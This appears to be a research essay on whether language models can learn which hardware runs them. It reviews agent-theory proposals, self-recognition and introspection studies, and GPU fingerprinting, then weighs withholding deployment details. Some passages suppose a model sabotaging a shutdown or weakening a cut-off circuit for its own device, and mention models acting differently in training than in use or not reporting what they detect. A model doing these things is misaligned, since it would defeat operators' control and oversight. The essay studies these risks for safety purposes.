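Wyeth and Hutter examine a variant, joint AIXI, that treats its own actions as products of the same laws as its observations. They analyze it mathematically in a very simple environment, where each observation repeats the agent's last action. If an adversary chooses the actions, joint AIXI can fail to learn even this pattern. It is unknown whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself. A standard adjustment to its probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment.

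They think more highly of reflective AIXI, which has a special oracle that lets it consider environments containing agents like itself. This removes the zero prior, but the agent still needs unlimited computing power. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a real agent is smaller than the world that contains it and cannot store even one complete hypothesis about that world. This is less of an obstacle to finding an accelerator, because a model can compare 98,304 rough hypotheses without a complete description of any of them.

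### Bridge hypotheses

In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger proposes that an agent should have explicit beliefs, which he calls *bridge hypotheses*, about how its data relate to the physical world. His toy agent, Cai, sees patches of cyan, magenta and yellow, and believes that it is a tile in a small grid of black, white and grey tiles. Two hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen so far but make different predictions. One is that each shade always produces the same colour, but the tiles change according to complicated laws. The other is that the laws are simple, but a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black.

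Cai therefore has to weigh the simplicity of its physics against that of its bridge. If it allows bridges of any complexity, it can believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each atom to some experience. If it insists on the simplest possible bridge, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states. In a follow-up, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger calls such hypotheses "extremely awkward", partly because a designer might penalise complexity in the bridge too heavily or too lightly relative to complexity in the physics.

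Bridges can also connect an agent's data to its own hardware. Bensinger imagines an agent that senses how much memory it is using and can infer that the universe contains a copy of itself with at least that much memory. If only one of the three accelerator types in the fleet had enough memory, the agent would get the 1.6 bits it needs to identify its type from this sense.

He argues that designers should not build in a bridge as a certainty, because they might be wrong about it and the hardware might change. The same applies to the linking premise. A model with a fixed rule that every log in a certain folder describes its own machine would draw false conclusions once its operator moved the model and left the folder behind. If it assigned the rule a probability instead, it could revise the rule when the logged faults no longer matched its own errors.

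One commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* objected that bridge hypotheses only postpone the problem, because nothing in them marks one end of the bridge as the self. This seems right, but the missing piece may be quite small. An agent could be built so that certain data always count as its own, like the robot whose elbow readings arrive already labelled as its own. A bridge hypothesis could then connect those data to a machine.

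### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel try to do without separate bridge rules. Their agent tries to infer which computations the universe runs, and whether its own program is among them, rather than which physical object produces its observations.

Each of the agent's hypotheses is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of programs. Suppose the agent does not know whether a certain program returns 0 or 1. If a physical state is compatible with either answer, nothing in that state depends on the program, so the universe need not be running it. But if the state is compatible with only one answer, the physical world carries information about the program's output. Kosoy and Appel's *bridge transform* uses such dependencies to determine which facts about computations the physical world contains. The agent then locates itself by finding the inputs on which its own source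 code is run.

Like Weatherson's approach, the method needs a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If the agent already knew the output of every program, every physical state would be compatible with only those outputs. Kosoy explains that the answer to "is the universe running 2 + 2?" would then always be yes.

Under the theory, if the two copies of the bridge model in racks 12 and 13 run the same program on the same input, they are a single computation that takes place twice. Kosoy says that it doesn't matter where a copy of the agent is when it sees a red room, only that the agent sees one. The question "which rack am I in?" therefore does not arise in the theory until the copies receive different inputs. An engineer who must decide which rack to switch off still needs to tell the copies apart.

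The theory requires that an agent never prefer a universe that runs fewer computations, other things being equal. Under this rule, an agent that cared only about its own experiences would have to regard its death as the worst possible outcome, and could never object to more copies of itself. About a year after publication, Kosoy called the rule's conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, but still considered the theory the best available guess at how an agent could reason about a world that contains it.

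This theory assumes that the agent knows its own source code, and that assumption supplies the linking premise. A language model usually cannot read its own weights. Even if it found a file of weights in a data centre and could prove that the machine in rack 12 was running them, it would still need to know that those weights were its own.

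## What existing systems show about engineering skill and self-knowledge

Infra-Bayesian agents are only theoretical, but AI systems have been improving real accelerators since at least 2025. Their work can show whether self-location is useful for hardware engineering in practice, but not whether engineering skill logically entails self-location, which the two-rack example already settled.

### How AlphaEvolve improves chips

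AlphaEvolve is a system in which Google's Gemini language models improve computer programs by repeated trial and selection. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced the system, it works in a loop:

1. Software assembles a prompt, using programs from earlier rounds.
2. Gemini proposes new programs. A fast version, Gemini Flash, supplies a wide range of ideas, and the stronger Gemini Pro supplies depth.
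3. Automatic evaluators check the programs, run them and score them.
4. A database stores the programs, and an evolutionary algorithm selects the ones that will go into later prompts.

Suppose Gemini's task is to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on an accelerator, and the score is the kernel's speed on a test machine. The score depends on the kernel and the test machine, but not on the machine that ran Gemini. If copies of Gemini in racks 12 and 13 propose the same kernel, both get the same score, so neither copy could have done better by knowing its rack. The exception would be a test on the same machine as Gemini, because Gemini's computation might slow the kernel down. Engineers have good reason to avoid that arrangement, since it would make the measurements unreliable.

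Gemini can also improve kernels with little knowledge of the test machine. If the machine has an unusually slow memory bank, for example, kernels that happen to avoid it will score better and appear in later prompts, where Gemini can imitate them without knowing that the bank exists.

The loop has produced substantial hardware engineering. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones, which made an important kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also rewrote part of a TPU's design in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. Google built the change into an upcoming TPU after checking that the circuit still worked correctly. The result of that check did not depend on where AlphaEvolve was running.

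Google DeepMind also used the loop on more than 50 open problems in mathematics and improved on the best known solution in about 20% of them. Gemini receives sphere-packing problems and circuit problems in the same form, as a request for a program that will score well.

AlphaEvolve found a rule that helps Borg, the software that assigns jobs in Google's data centres, recover an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. This problem resembles the one faced by the scheduler that had to keep heavy jobs off its own rack. That scheduler could benefit from locating itself because it ran on one of the machines it managed and kept making decisions. Gemini instead wrote a simple rule in readable code, which Borg can apply whether or not Gemini is running.

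Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 engineers were regularly using the system to design the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, called an earlier circuit an example of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Gemini could not have been running on a chip that existed only as a design, so it would have been wrong if it had concluded during the work that it was. An operator might later run the same weights on the finished chip, but only after the design work was over.

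The results show that Gemini could do this work without self-locating knowledge, because no step in the loop required it. Gemini may have had such knowledge anyway. Google has often written about running its models on TPUs, and Gemini may well have learned this from its training text. Neither announcement reports a test of what Gemini knew about the machines running it.

### Models that tune the systems that serve them

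Other developers have since used models on systems closer to the models themselves. Gülen (2026) reported in *GPT 5.3 Codex is here and it debugged its own training* that in February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model to play an instrumental part in creating itself. The finished model did not exist during its own training, so an earlier version must have done the debugging. Here, as in Dean's remark, "itself" refers to a series of versions.

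A stronger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI reported that a model had worked on the kind of system that serves it. GPT-5.6 Sol, working through the programming agent Codex, helped improve how the company's inference system routes and schedules requests, which kernels it runs and how it reuses stored results, in order to get more tokens out of the same hardware.

Suppose an engineer asks GPT-5.6 Sol for a faster kernel for serving GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model knows its own name, it can infer that the kernel is meant for machines like the ones running it. That would be self-locating knowledge of a device type, gained just by reading the request. But the inference would not make the kernel faster or identify an individual device.

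Agents can do the same kind of work on a system that serves some other model. In *SEIS* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents working without human help redesigned a complete inference engine, the software that handles requests to a model. The engine served Qwen3-0.6B on an H100. The agents raised its throughput to 3.27 times the original, and it outperformed three leading engines on single requests. Qwen3-0.6B is very small and presumably could not have done the redesign, so the agents almost certainly ran on a different model. The task did not require them to have any special relation to the hardware.

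The agents in Xu and colleagues' experiment worked in sessions that each inherited code and experience from earlier ones, and this worked better than independent attempts. A long project therefore benefits from a memory of what has been tried. But a session can use an earlier session's notes without regarding that session as itself, just as an engineer can use a predecessor's notes.

In *CompoundingKernel* (November 2026), Dumoulin ran more than a thousand agents at once to write kernels for Nvidia's B200 accelerator. Each agent received a definition of the operation but no example kernel, and checks outside the model decided whether its kernel was correct. The resulting kernels took first place on three public leaderboards, and on 209 problems they ran 4.40 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline. Dumoulin found that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limited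 the search, which suggests that similar systems currently face the same limit. The agents needed more information about how kernels performed on the test machines, which need not be the machines running the agents.

This division of labour is common. *RoofLang* (2026) describes several kernel-writing systems that rely on correctness checks, repeated speed tests and profiling, which records where a program spends its time. But people designed these systems to keep evaluation separate from the model. An agent that had to ration its own computing time for months would face different demands, and good results on kernels are weak evidence of how it would handle them.

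### A circuit fitted to one chip

An experiment by Adrian Thompson shows that a design can depend closely on one individual device without representing that device. His 1996 paper, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, describes a circuit that artificial evolution produced on a physical field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose cells a user can rewire by loading a new configuration. Evolution could use a 10 × 10 corner of the cells.

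The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at five volts for one and zero for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. Each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, but the tones repeated only every 0.1 or 1 millisecond. Many people thought the task was impossible.

A computer started with 50 random configurations, each a string of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones and measured how much the average output differed between the two frequencies. It kept the best configuration, then recombined and mutated high-scoring ones to produce the other 49 for the next generation. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit separated the tones perfectly.

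Only 32 of the 100 cells contributed to the result. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed their values. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked over the temperature range of about 10°C that it was exposed to during evolution, but made errors when Thompson put a light bulb near the chip or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

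Thompson then loaded the final population of configurations onto a different region of the same chip. The best circuit from the old region lost about 7% of its fitness. Another came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

Chips of the same model differ measurably. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded the same oscillator onto four FPGAs of a newer model under the same room conditions. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of almost 6%.

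Thompson's circuit was therefore adapted to one corner of one chip, but none of its 1,800 bits named or described that chip. Similarly, the remarks that people in Z-land make about rain depend on a place that nothing in their language stands for. The evolutionary program had no description of the chip's quirks either. They affected the design only through the fitness scores, as a slow memory bank could affect AlphaEvolve's kernels.

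So a system can fit a device closely without knowing anything about it. The experiment is much weaker evidence about language models, because a circuit this simple could not have represented itself. A language model that exploited a quirk of its hardware might also represent that hardware, and one would have to examine the model to find out.

Thompson planned to make later circuits less dependent on one chip by testing each circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that had to work on all ten could not rely on a quirk of any one. Similarly, if a language model is served on several types of accelerator, a behavior that helps only on one type will be useless when the model runs on another.

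### Models that recognise their own messages

If engineering skill brought self-knowledge, models that are better at science should also tend to know more about themselves. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from 25 open-weight models by 14 developers.

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text. Headers mark each message as coming from the user, from the model itself (the "assistant") or from the system message, which contains the operator's instructions. Li and colleagues put the same neutral text under each of the three headers and compared the model's internal activity. At each layer, or stage of the network's computation, they calculated

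*R*_A = *D*_US / ((*D*_AU + *D*_AS) / 2),

where *D*_US is the distance between the activity for the user version and the system version, and *D*_AU and *D*_AS are the distances from the assistant version to those two. A low value means that the model represents the assistant version as the odd one out. For example, if the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 8 units from each, *R*_A is 0.25. The corresponding ratios for the other two versions are both 1.6.

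Li and colleagues call such a difference a self-index. They counted a layer as having one if *R*_A was the lowest of the three ratios for at least 80% of the test texts, and a model as having one if this held for at least one layer after the first third of the network. Thirteen of the 25 models met the criterion for a model.

They then asked each model who had written the message: the model, the user or the system. Seven models recognised their own messages, meaning that they answered "you" at least ten percentage points more often for the assistant version than for either of the others. All seven were among the thirteen with a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, this would happen with a probability of only

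C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*.

Scientific skill appeared to make little difference. Li and colleagues assigned each model level 0 if it had neither property, 1 if it had only a self-index and 2 if it also had recognition. For the 16 models whose developers had published scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the rank correlation between level and score was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

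This counts against a strong link between scientific knowledge and self-recognition, but 16 models are too few to rule out a moderate one. The true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.45 and 0.55. In addition, GPQA tests general science rather than hardware engineering.

Li and colleagues also tested more directly whether a model can lose self-recognition and keep its other abilities. A model's internal activity at each point is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a particular combination of them. The researchers found the eight directions in each layer along which the assistant and user versions differed most. When a model read one of its own messages, they replaced its activity along those directions with the values from the user version and left everything else unchanged.

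They did this with six models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. In all seven cases the model stopped recognising its own messages, answering "you" at most 7% of the time. The opposite edit made models claim some of the user's messages. The edited models still gave the last number in the message correctly at least 93% of the time, and did as well on multiplying two-digit numbers. In these models, then, simple arithmetic does not depend on the self-index. The experiment did not test anything like designing a circuit over several weeks.

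The self-index can also affect what a model does. In a number-guessing game, a message announced that whoever wrote it had chosen the secret number. Nobody asked the model who the writer was, but it had to work this out to know whether to guess or wait for a guess. In models that could play the game properly, editing the self-index changed the role they took. The index therefore connects information to action, as Anderson and Perlis require of a self-representation.

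But a model can recognise its own messages without knowing which device it runs on, because the headers it relies on are part of the text and are identical on every machine. If an operator ran two copies of a model in racks 12 and 13, both could recognise their messages, but neither would know which rack it was in. Li and colleagues tested GLM-5.3-Flash both through its developer's interface and on their own machines, and it recognised its messages in both places. It also identifies as its own any text under the assistant header, including text that a researcher put there.

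Recognising its own text could still give a model part of what it needs to find its device. The maintenance model, for example, had to regard the half-finished report in its input as its own before it could learn its rack from a matching file. Seven of the 25 models can recognise their own text, at least when asked.

The ability can also be fragile. Qwen3.8-27B normally answered "you" for about 79% of its own messages. When Li and colleagues removed the empty reasoning section that the chat format adds before each of these messages, the figure fell to 10%.

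Two earlier versions of Qwen have the same architecture but no self-index, so the difference probably comes from training. Li and colleagues suggest that models acquire the index when they learn to act as agents, because an agent has to keep its own records separate from user requests and tool output. They have not tested this by comparing a model before and after such training. If they are right, engineering agents will tend to acquire a self-index, as will agents trained for unrelated tasks such as booking flights.

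### What tests of self-knowledge ask

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) mentions early tests that asked language models about their own architecture and training, with inconclusive results. It also describes a case in which a user asked GPT-3.5 for the source code at its own web address. The model invented code that called a large language model much like itself, probably because it had learned enough about OpenAI from its training text to make a plausible guess.

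The best-known early collection of tests is the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives an example in which the prompt tells the model to answer in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. General knowledge about AI is not enough to follow this instruction, because the model must also apply the description "an AI" to itself. Perry's camper faces a similar question about whether the lake in front of him is Gilmore Lake. In another example, Claude 3 Opus, when asked to describe its situation, inferred that it was part of a study of self-awareness in AI, which the prompt had not mentioned.

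A successor reuses some of these questions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on 14,381 items covering 15 abilities. Three of the abilities draw on the earlier dataset:

- *Minimal self* is a grasp of what the model is and can do. One question asks whether it needs three meals a day.
- *Self-recognition* is the ability to tell a passage that the model wrote from one that a person wrote, without a header to show which is which.
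- *Stage judgement* is the ability to tell whether a text comes from training, testing or ordinary use.

The models averaged about 81% on minimal self, where guessing would give 50%. Stage judgement comes closest to a question about location, but it concerns the stage of a model's development and use. A model could answer every such question correctly without knowing anything about the machine running it.

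Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that awareness is distinct from general ability, though they also found that more advanced models tended to score higher. They cite, among other examples, two models with nearly equal user ratings but awareness scores 24.2 points apart. That gap is inconsistent with their other figures, because all 18 overall scores lie between 45.8 and 66.1, a range of 20.3 points. The overall score is also a poor measure of self-knowledge, since it includes tasks such as understanding other people's beliefs and planning how to stack blocks.

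None of the 15 abilities concerns hardware, and none of the sample questions in *AwarenessBench* is about what a model runs on. The nearest result is in *Anosognosia in LLMs* and concerns numerical precision, but a model could fail to notice its precision and still know what type of chip it runs on. Li, Xu and colleagues could have tested some of the open models on this, because they ran them on their own cluster of eight H100 GPUs and so knew the correct answer.

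## What can reach a model about the device that computes it

If Li, Xu and colleagues had asked their open models what hardware they ran on, many would probably have correctly answered "GPUs". Under Šekrst's Causation Condition, that would be evidence of self-location only if the hardware had influenced the answer. Information about a device could reach a model in five ways.

| Route | Can it carry the device type? | Can it carry the individual device? | Does a linking premise come with it? |
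|---|---|---|---|
| Text in training | Yes | Hardly ever | Only if the text names the model and the model knows its own name |
| Text in the prompt | Yes | Yes | Only if the text says that this device runs the model |
| Results from tools | Yes | Yes | No, because the tools may run on another machine |
| Timing | Roughly | Hardly ever | Only if the model knows that the delay was its own |
| The arithmetic itself | Often | Only if operations race each other | Nearly always |

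Training text can describe the chips a company generally uses, but it can hardly identify the machine that will run a given copy of the model, because the operator usually chooses the machine after training. A prompt can be much more specific. The sentence "you are running on the H100 in rack 12" supplies the chip type, the individual device and the premise linking that device to the model, whereas a maintenance log for rack 12 supplies only the first two.

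A language model can learn little about its hardware from timing, because it receives words but not the intervals between them. It can learn about time only from text, such as time stamps that software adds to messages. If it wrote 2,000 words between two stamps 20 seconds apart, it can infer that its hardware is fairly fast. But a fast chip serving many users may take as long as a slower chip serving few.

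An outside observer can learn more from timing. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes how a server can check where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. A model could try the same thing by using its tools to contact distant servers, but it would be locating the machine that runs the tools.

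Unlike the other routes, the arithmetic doesn't depend on any text. The numbers inside a model come from the hardware that computes it, so any trace the hardware leaves in them concerns the model's own device, just as the robot's elbow sensor could only measure that robot's elbow. The trace can be out of date when one group of chips processes the prompt and another writes the answer, because the stored keys and values still contain the first group's rounding errors.

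### If every device computed the same function

Suppose that every device in a fleet computes exactly the same function, bit for bit, and that the input contains nothing that depends on the device. Any random numbers used to choose words also come from a source unrelated to the device. Then for every input *x*, output *y* and pair of devices *d* and *d*′,

P(*y* | *x*, *d*) = P(*y* | *x*, *d*′).

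The output is equally likely on every candidate device, so by Bayes's rule it provides no information about which device produced it. If the intermediate steps are also identical across devices, nothing that happens inside the model provides that information either.

The example that Byrnes withdrew from *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* used the same reasoning, which is still sound as an argument about evidence. A commenter on the post objected that GPUs aren't deterministic. If that were true in general, the ideal case would never occur in practice.

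### Why real chips give different answers

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits, and they round the result of each addition to fit. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sum of 100.4, 0.4 and 0.5, rounding to a whole number after each addition. Adding 100.4 and 0.4 first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101, and adding 0.5 then gives 101.5, which rounds to 102. Adding 0.4 and 0.5 first gives 0.9, which rounds to 1, and adding 100.4 then gives 101.4, which rounds to 101.

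The effect also appears on real accelerators. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, take two matrices, *A* and *B*, with 100 rows and 100 columns each. Every entry of *A* is 0.02 and every entry of *B* is 0.005. The quantity tr(*A*ᵀ*B*) is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, so its exact value is

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 1.

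An Nvidia A100 returned about 0.99999994, and an H100 returned about 0.99999905. Both chips were working correctly, but they rounded differently during the calculation, and the H100's error ended up 16 times as large.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) traces such differences to both hardware and software. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and its circuits determine how it groups them at the lowest level. In one common number format, for example, a unit of the A100 adds eight products to a running total in a single step. Software determines the order of additions above that level. GPUs also use built-in tables to approximate functions such as exponentials, and these tables differ between chip generations.

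The differences can grow large enough to change a model's answer. Wimbauer and colleagues asked the same model a yes-or-no question about the 1966 World Cup on three systems. It gave "yes" a probability of 38% on an A100, and of 50% and 56% on two H100 systems with different inference software. The answer changed only on the last system. The two H100 results show that software alone can make a difference, so an unusual answer is not necessarily due to the chip.

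### Reproducible results and identical cards

The commenter's objection is mostly wrong for current language models. Cankaya ran models on rented Nvidia GPUs with standard inference software, usually on prompts of about 10,000 tokens. When he repeated a run with the same type of GPU, software, number format, division of work between chips and batch size (the number of requests the hardware processes together), the results were almost always identical to the last bit.

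Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that results still often look random to users. A user cannot see the batch size, which may change between requests. In Cankaya's tests, changing the number of other requests often altered a model's results, but changing the words in those requests never did. Some of the variation a user sees therefore depends on how busy the machine is, not on which machine it is.

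Cankaya also compared A100s from two cloud providers, and their outputs were identical. The results of ordinary arithmetic therefore depend on the type of device but not on the individual device. If racks 12 and 13 use the same type of accelerator, software and batch size, two copies of the bridge model given the same input will compute identical numbers throughout.

The rounding doesn't prove that a certain type of chip is present either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the arithmetic of four types of Nvidia GPU. In one test of a model's attention block, which combines information from different words, all 71 million intermediate values matched those from a real GPU. A model run with this program would have a GPU's rounding errors even with no GPU present. But the program is slow and few operators would serve a model with it, so in practice the rounding is still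 good evidence of the chip's type.

### How well outside observers can identify a device

Zhang and colleagues wanted to help customers check whether a provider was using the GPUs it advertised. Their best results came when the observer had a copy of the same model and could read its output probabilities. They ran the model in 18 configurations, combining three types of GPU, two number formats and three versions of the attention software, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. From 256 requests, the classifier identified the right configuration 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. All its errors came in one of the two number formats. In a simpler test with only two types of GPU, it was always right.

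Two other results show the limits of the method. In tests with image models, Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish an RTX8000 from an RTX2080Ti, because the two did the relevant calculations in the same way. If two types of device in a fleet shared their arithmetic like this, rounding could not fully reveal even the device type. The method also worked much less well on language models that the classifier had not seen in training. On those models, the classifier only had to recognise the number format, not the GPU, and its average accuracy ranged from 22.7% to 60.3%, where guessing would give 25%.

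Wimbauer and colleagues identified the software and hardware running a model from only the text of its replies. They tested three small language models on 30 configurations, built from four inference engines, six attention implementations and three types of GPU. At temperature zero, where a model always chooses the most probable next word, their classifiers identified all three components perfectly with as few as 113 questions.

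Higher temperatures add randomness to the choice of words, which hides much of the signal. Average accuracy in identifying the type of GPU fell to 78% at a temperature of 0.3 and 58% at 0.9, even though the classifiers combined 50 replies to each question. Guessing would give 33%. When the observer had trained the classifiers at a different temperature from the one in use, accuracy was only 34–42%.

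Wimbauer and colleagues add that the method may not work at all against companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An observer has to build a copy of each candidate system and collect its replies, which isn't possible when the software is secret. Even the perfect score at temperature zero depended on such copies, because the classifiers only had to match each set of replies to one they had already seen.

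### Races between operations

The main exception to reproducible arithmetic is a race condition, in which the result depends on which of several operations finishes first. Byrnes warned in 2019 that a race condition in a system's code could leak information about the physical machine into the system's world model.

Cankaya found races of this kind in some software for models with compressed weights. With one kernel, the model Qwen 3 8B gave identical results on every run. With another, parallel operations added their results to a shared total in whatever order they finished, and the model's probabilities varied from run to run. Such kernels are now rare in systems that serve models, but some training software still uses them.

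A race between processors can also identify an individual chip. Tee and Happel wrote a program that makes a GPU's processors race to increase a shared counter. Small manufacturing differences affect the order in which they succeed, and the program records this order over many rounds as a fingerprint. Tee and Happel ran it ten times with each of two settings on 24 H200s, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each.

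For each GPU and setting, Tee and Happel kept eight runs as a reference and compared the other two with the references for all 24 GPUs. The closest match came from the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match from a pair of runs, they were right every time. All the GPUs were of the same type, so the matches identified individual GPUs. But 24 is a small number, and they have not yet shown that the fingerprints survive transport, a restart or changes in temperature.

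It is unclear whether a race in a model's own software would reveal as much. Tee and Happel designed their program to bring out the differences between chips, and refined it by trial and error. Cankaya describes the order of operations in an ordinary kernel as effectively random, and variation that differs on every run can't identify a chip. The randomness could hide a slight pattern specific to each chip, but neither study looked for one in a model's activity. Byrnes's leak is a real possibility for individual devices, but these experiments do not show it happening in a language model.

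### What a model would need to do this from the inside

In all these studies, the observer compared a device's output with records from known machines. A model has no such records. It processes an input on one device and has no access to what another device would have produced. An observer can tell that 0.99999905 came from the H100 by comparing it with the A100's result. In a model, the same rounding error would only slightly change some internal numbers.

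*Anosognosia in LLMs* shows that text can identify which version of a model wrote it when there are other texts to compare it with, but reveals almost nothing alone. The paper studies quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The researchers trained a model to recognise text from 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of itself. Given a text from each version, it learned to pick out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time. Given a single text, it named the right version only about 38% of the time, where guessing would give 33%.

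To identify its device type from its own computation, a model would need a mechanism that detects the rounding errors despite the much larger differences between inputs. It would also need to match each pattern of errors to a device type. The experiments described here do not test this directly. The closest ones test whether a model detects changes that researchers make to its internal activity, or activations.

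Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added patterns that represent concepts, such as "dust" or "poetry", to the activations of Claude models. He told the models that he might do this and asked whether they noticed anything. In the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the pattern and named the concept about 20% of the time. It never reported a pattern in the 100 trials where none was added.

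Rounding errors do not represent concepts, so Lindsey's tests with random patterns are more relevant. The model detected the patterns in only 9 of 100 trials, and they had to be considerably stronger than the concepts. The warning also mattered, since only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected an added concept when Lindsey simply asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual. A model in normal use gets no warning that its hardware might affect its activations.

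A model in such experiments can say "yes" without having detected the added pattern. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that added patterns made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to say "yes" to any question, which fully explained its apparent ability to detect them. Lindsey checked for this bias in Opus 4.1 and did not find it. Hahami and colleagues then asked Llama which of ten sentences they had altered, a task where a bias towards "yes" could not help. It answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but only when the change was made in an early layer.

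A model's denial can also be misleading. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied that anyone had added a concept, although its internal activity showed that it had detected one. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model that says it cannot sense its hardware might likewise have information that it does not report.

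*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) studies changes that are more like hardware errors because they have no meaning. Dropout sets a random share of the activations to zero, and Gaussian noise adds a small random number to each. The researchers applied one of these to the activations for one of two sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. All eight open models reached around 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100%.

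The models succeeded only when the change was strong enough, and even the one most sensitive to dropout did not detect it until it removed more than 1.2% of the values. Dropout at that rate changes a list of activations by about 11% of its size, since the relative change at rate *p* is roughly √(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For comparison, Cankaya found that a major update to the software library for GPU arithmetic changed a model's internal activity by 1–5%. The figures are not exactly comparable, because Fornasiere and colleagues applied dropout separately at every layer, but they suggest that rounding differences may be too small for these models to detect.

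A model that recognised dropout might still infer that it was being trained, because developers use dropout mainly in training. It would then have self-locating knowledge about when it is running, but not about which device it runs on. Fornasiere and colleagues worry that such a model could behave differently in training and in use.

Detecting a device's rounding is also harder than detecting a change to one sentence, because rounding affects the whole computation. In the experiments with noise, the model could compare the altered sentence with the rest of the prompt. Quantization, like rounding, affects every word, but it is easier to detect than the type of GPU because Cankaya found that it affects the results more.

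Yet the four models in *Anosognosia in LLMs* could not reliably report whether they were quantized. Their answers were much the same at 8 bits as at 16. One of them, Qwen3-32B, was also among the models that could locate noise perfectly, but its answers hardly changed even at 4 bits. A simple classifier that read the models' activations could tell the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions apart with nearly 100% accuracy, so the information was present inside the models, but they did not use it when they answered.

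Training partly solved this problem. With a small set of added trainable weights, models learned to report their own precision in about 600 training steps. But they failed on quantization methods that were not used in training, and even on different settings of a method that was. They had learned to label particular patterns rather than recognise quantization in general.

A model could perhaps learn to recognise types of accelerator in the same way, if a developer ran it on each type during training and told it which one it was running on. A developer could do this by accident, by training on several types with the name of the current one in the prompt. The model might then recognise an H100 without being told, but still fail to recognise a type it had never run on. As with the two schedulers on identical input, this training could not teach it to distinguish two H100s that gave identical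 results.

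## Whether withholding deployment details prevents self-location

Researchers have not yet shown a language model identifying its device from rounding errors, so text remains the main way a model could learn what hardware it runs on. A developer controls much of that text, because it chooses the model's training documents and writes the software that assembles most prompts. A developer that wants a model to understand hardware in general, but not to know which hardware is its own, can therefore try withholding deployment details. Whether this works depends on which belief the developer wants to prevent.

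### Three beliefs about one's own device

A model could hold any of three self-locating beliefs about its hardware:

- "Some device computes me."
- "A device of type *T* computes me", where *T* might be the H100.
- "Device *d* computes me", where *d* might be the machine in rack 12.

A model can form the general belief that some device computes it without evidence about the operator's machines. The belief follows from the premises that programs run on devices and that the model is a program. Any system that can engineer hardware knows the first premise. Believing the second requires no information about a company, building or serial number, so hiding names and places doesn't prevent it.

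How much it matters that a model knows it runs on some accelerator in a fleet depends on the model's work. Suppose technicians plan to shut down one of the fleet's 98,304 accelerators on Tuesday, and a model with an objective that extends beyond that day reads about the plan. If the model knows only that it runs on one of these accelerators, the one being shut down is very unlikely to be its own, so it has almost no reason to interfere. Now suppose a model is designing the cut-off circuit for one of the fleet's three types of accelerator. If it doesn't know its own type, there is a one-in-three chance that the circuit will control its own power, which may be reason enough to weaken the circuit. Withholding the names and locations of machines is therefore better protection in maintenance, where each action affects a particular machine, than in design.

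### Three withholding policies

| Policy | What it blocks | What still gets through | Cost in engineering usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving deployment details out of prompts and tool results | Most routes to "device *d* computes me" | "Some device computes me", and guesses about the type based on training text | Very low for design, high for maintaining the machines that run the model |
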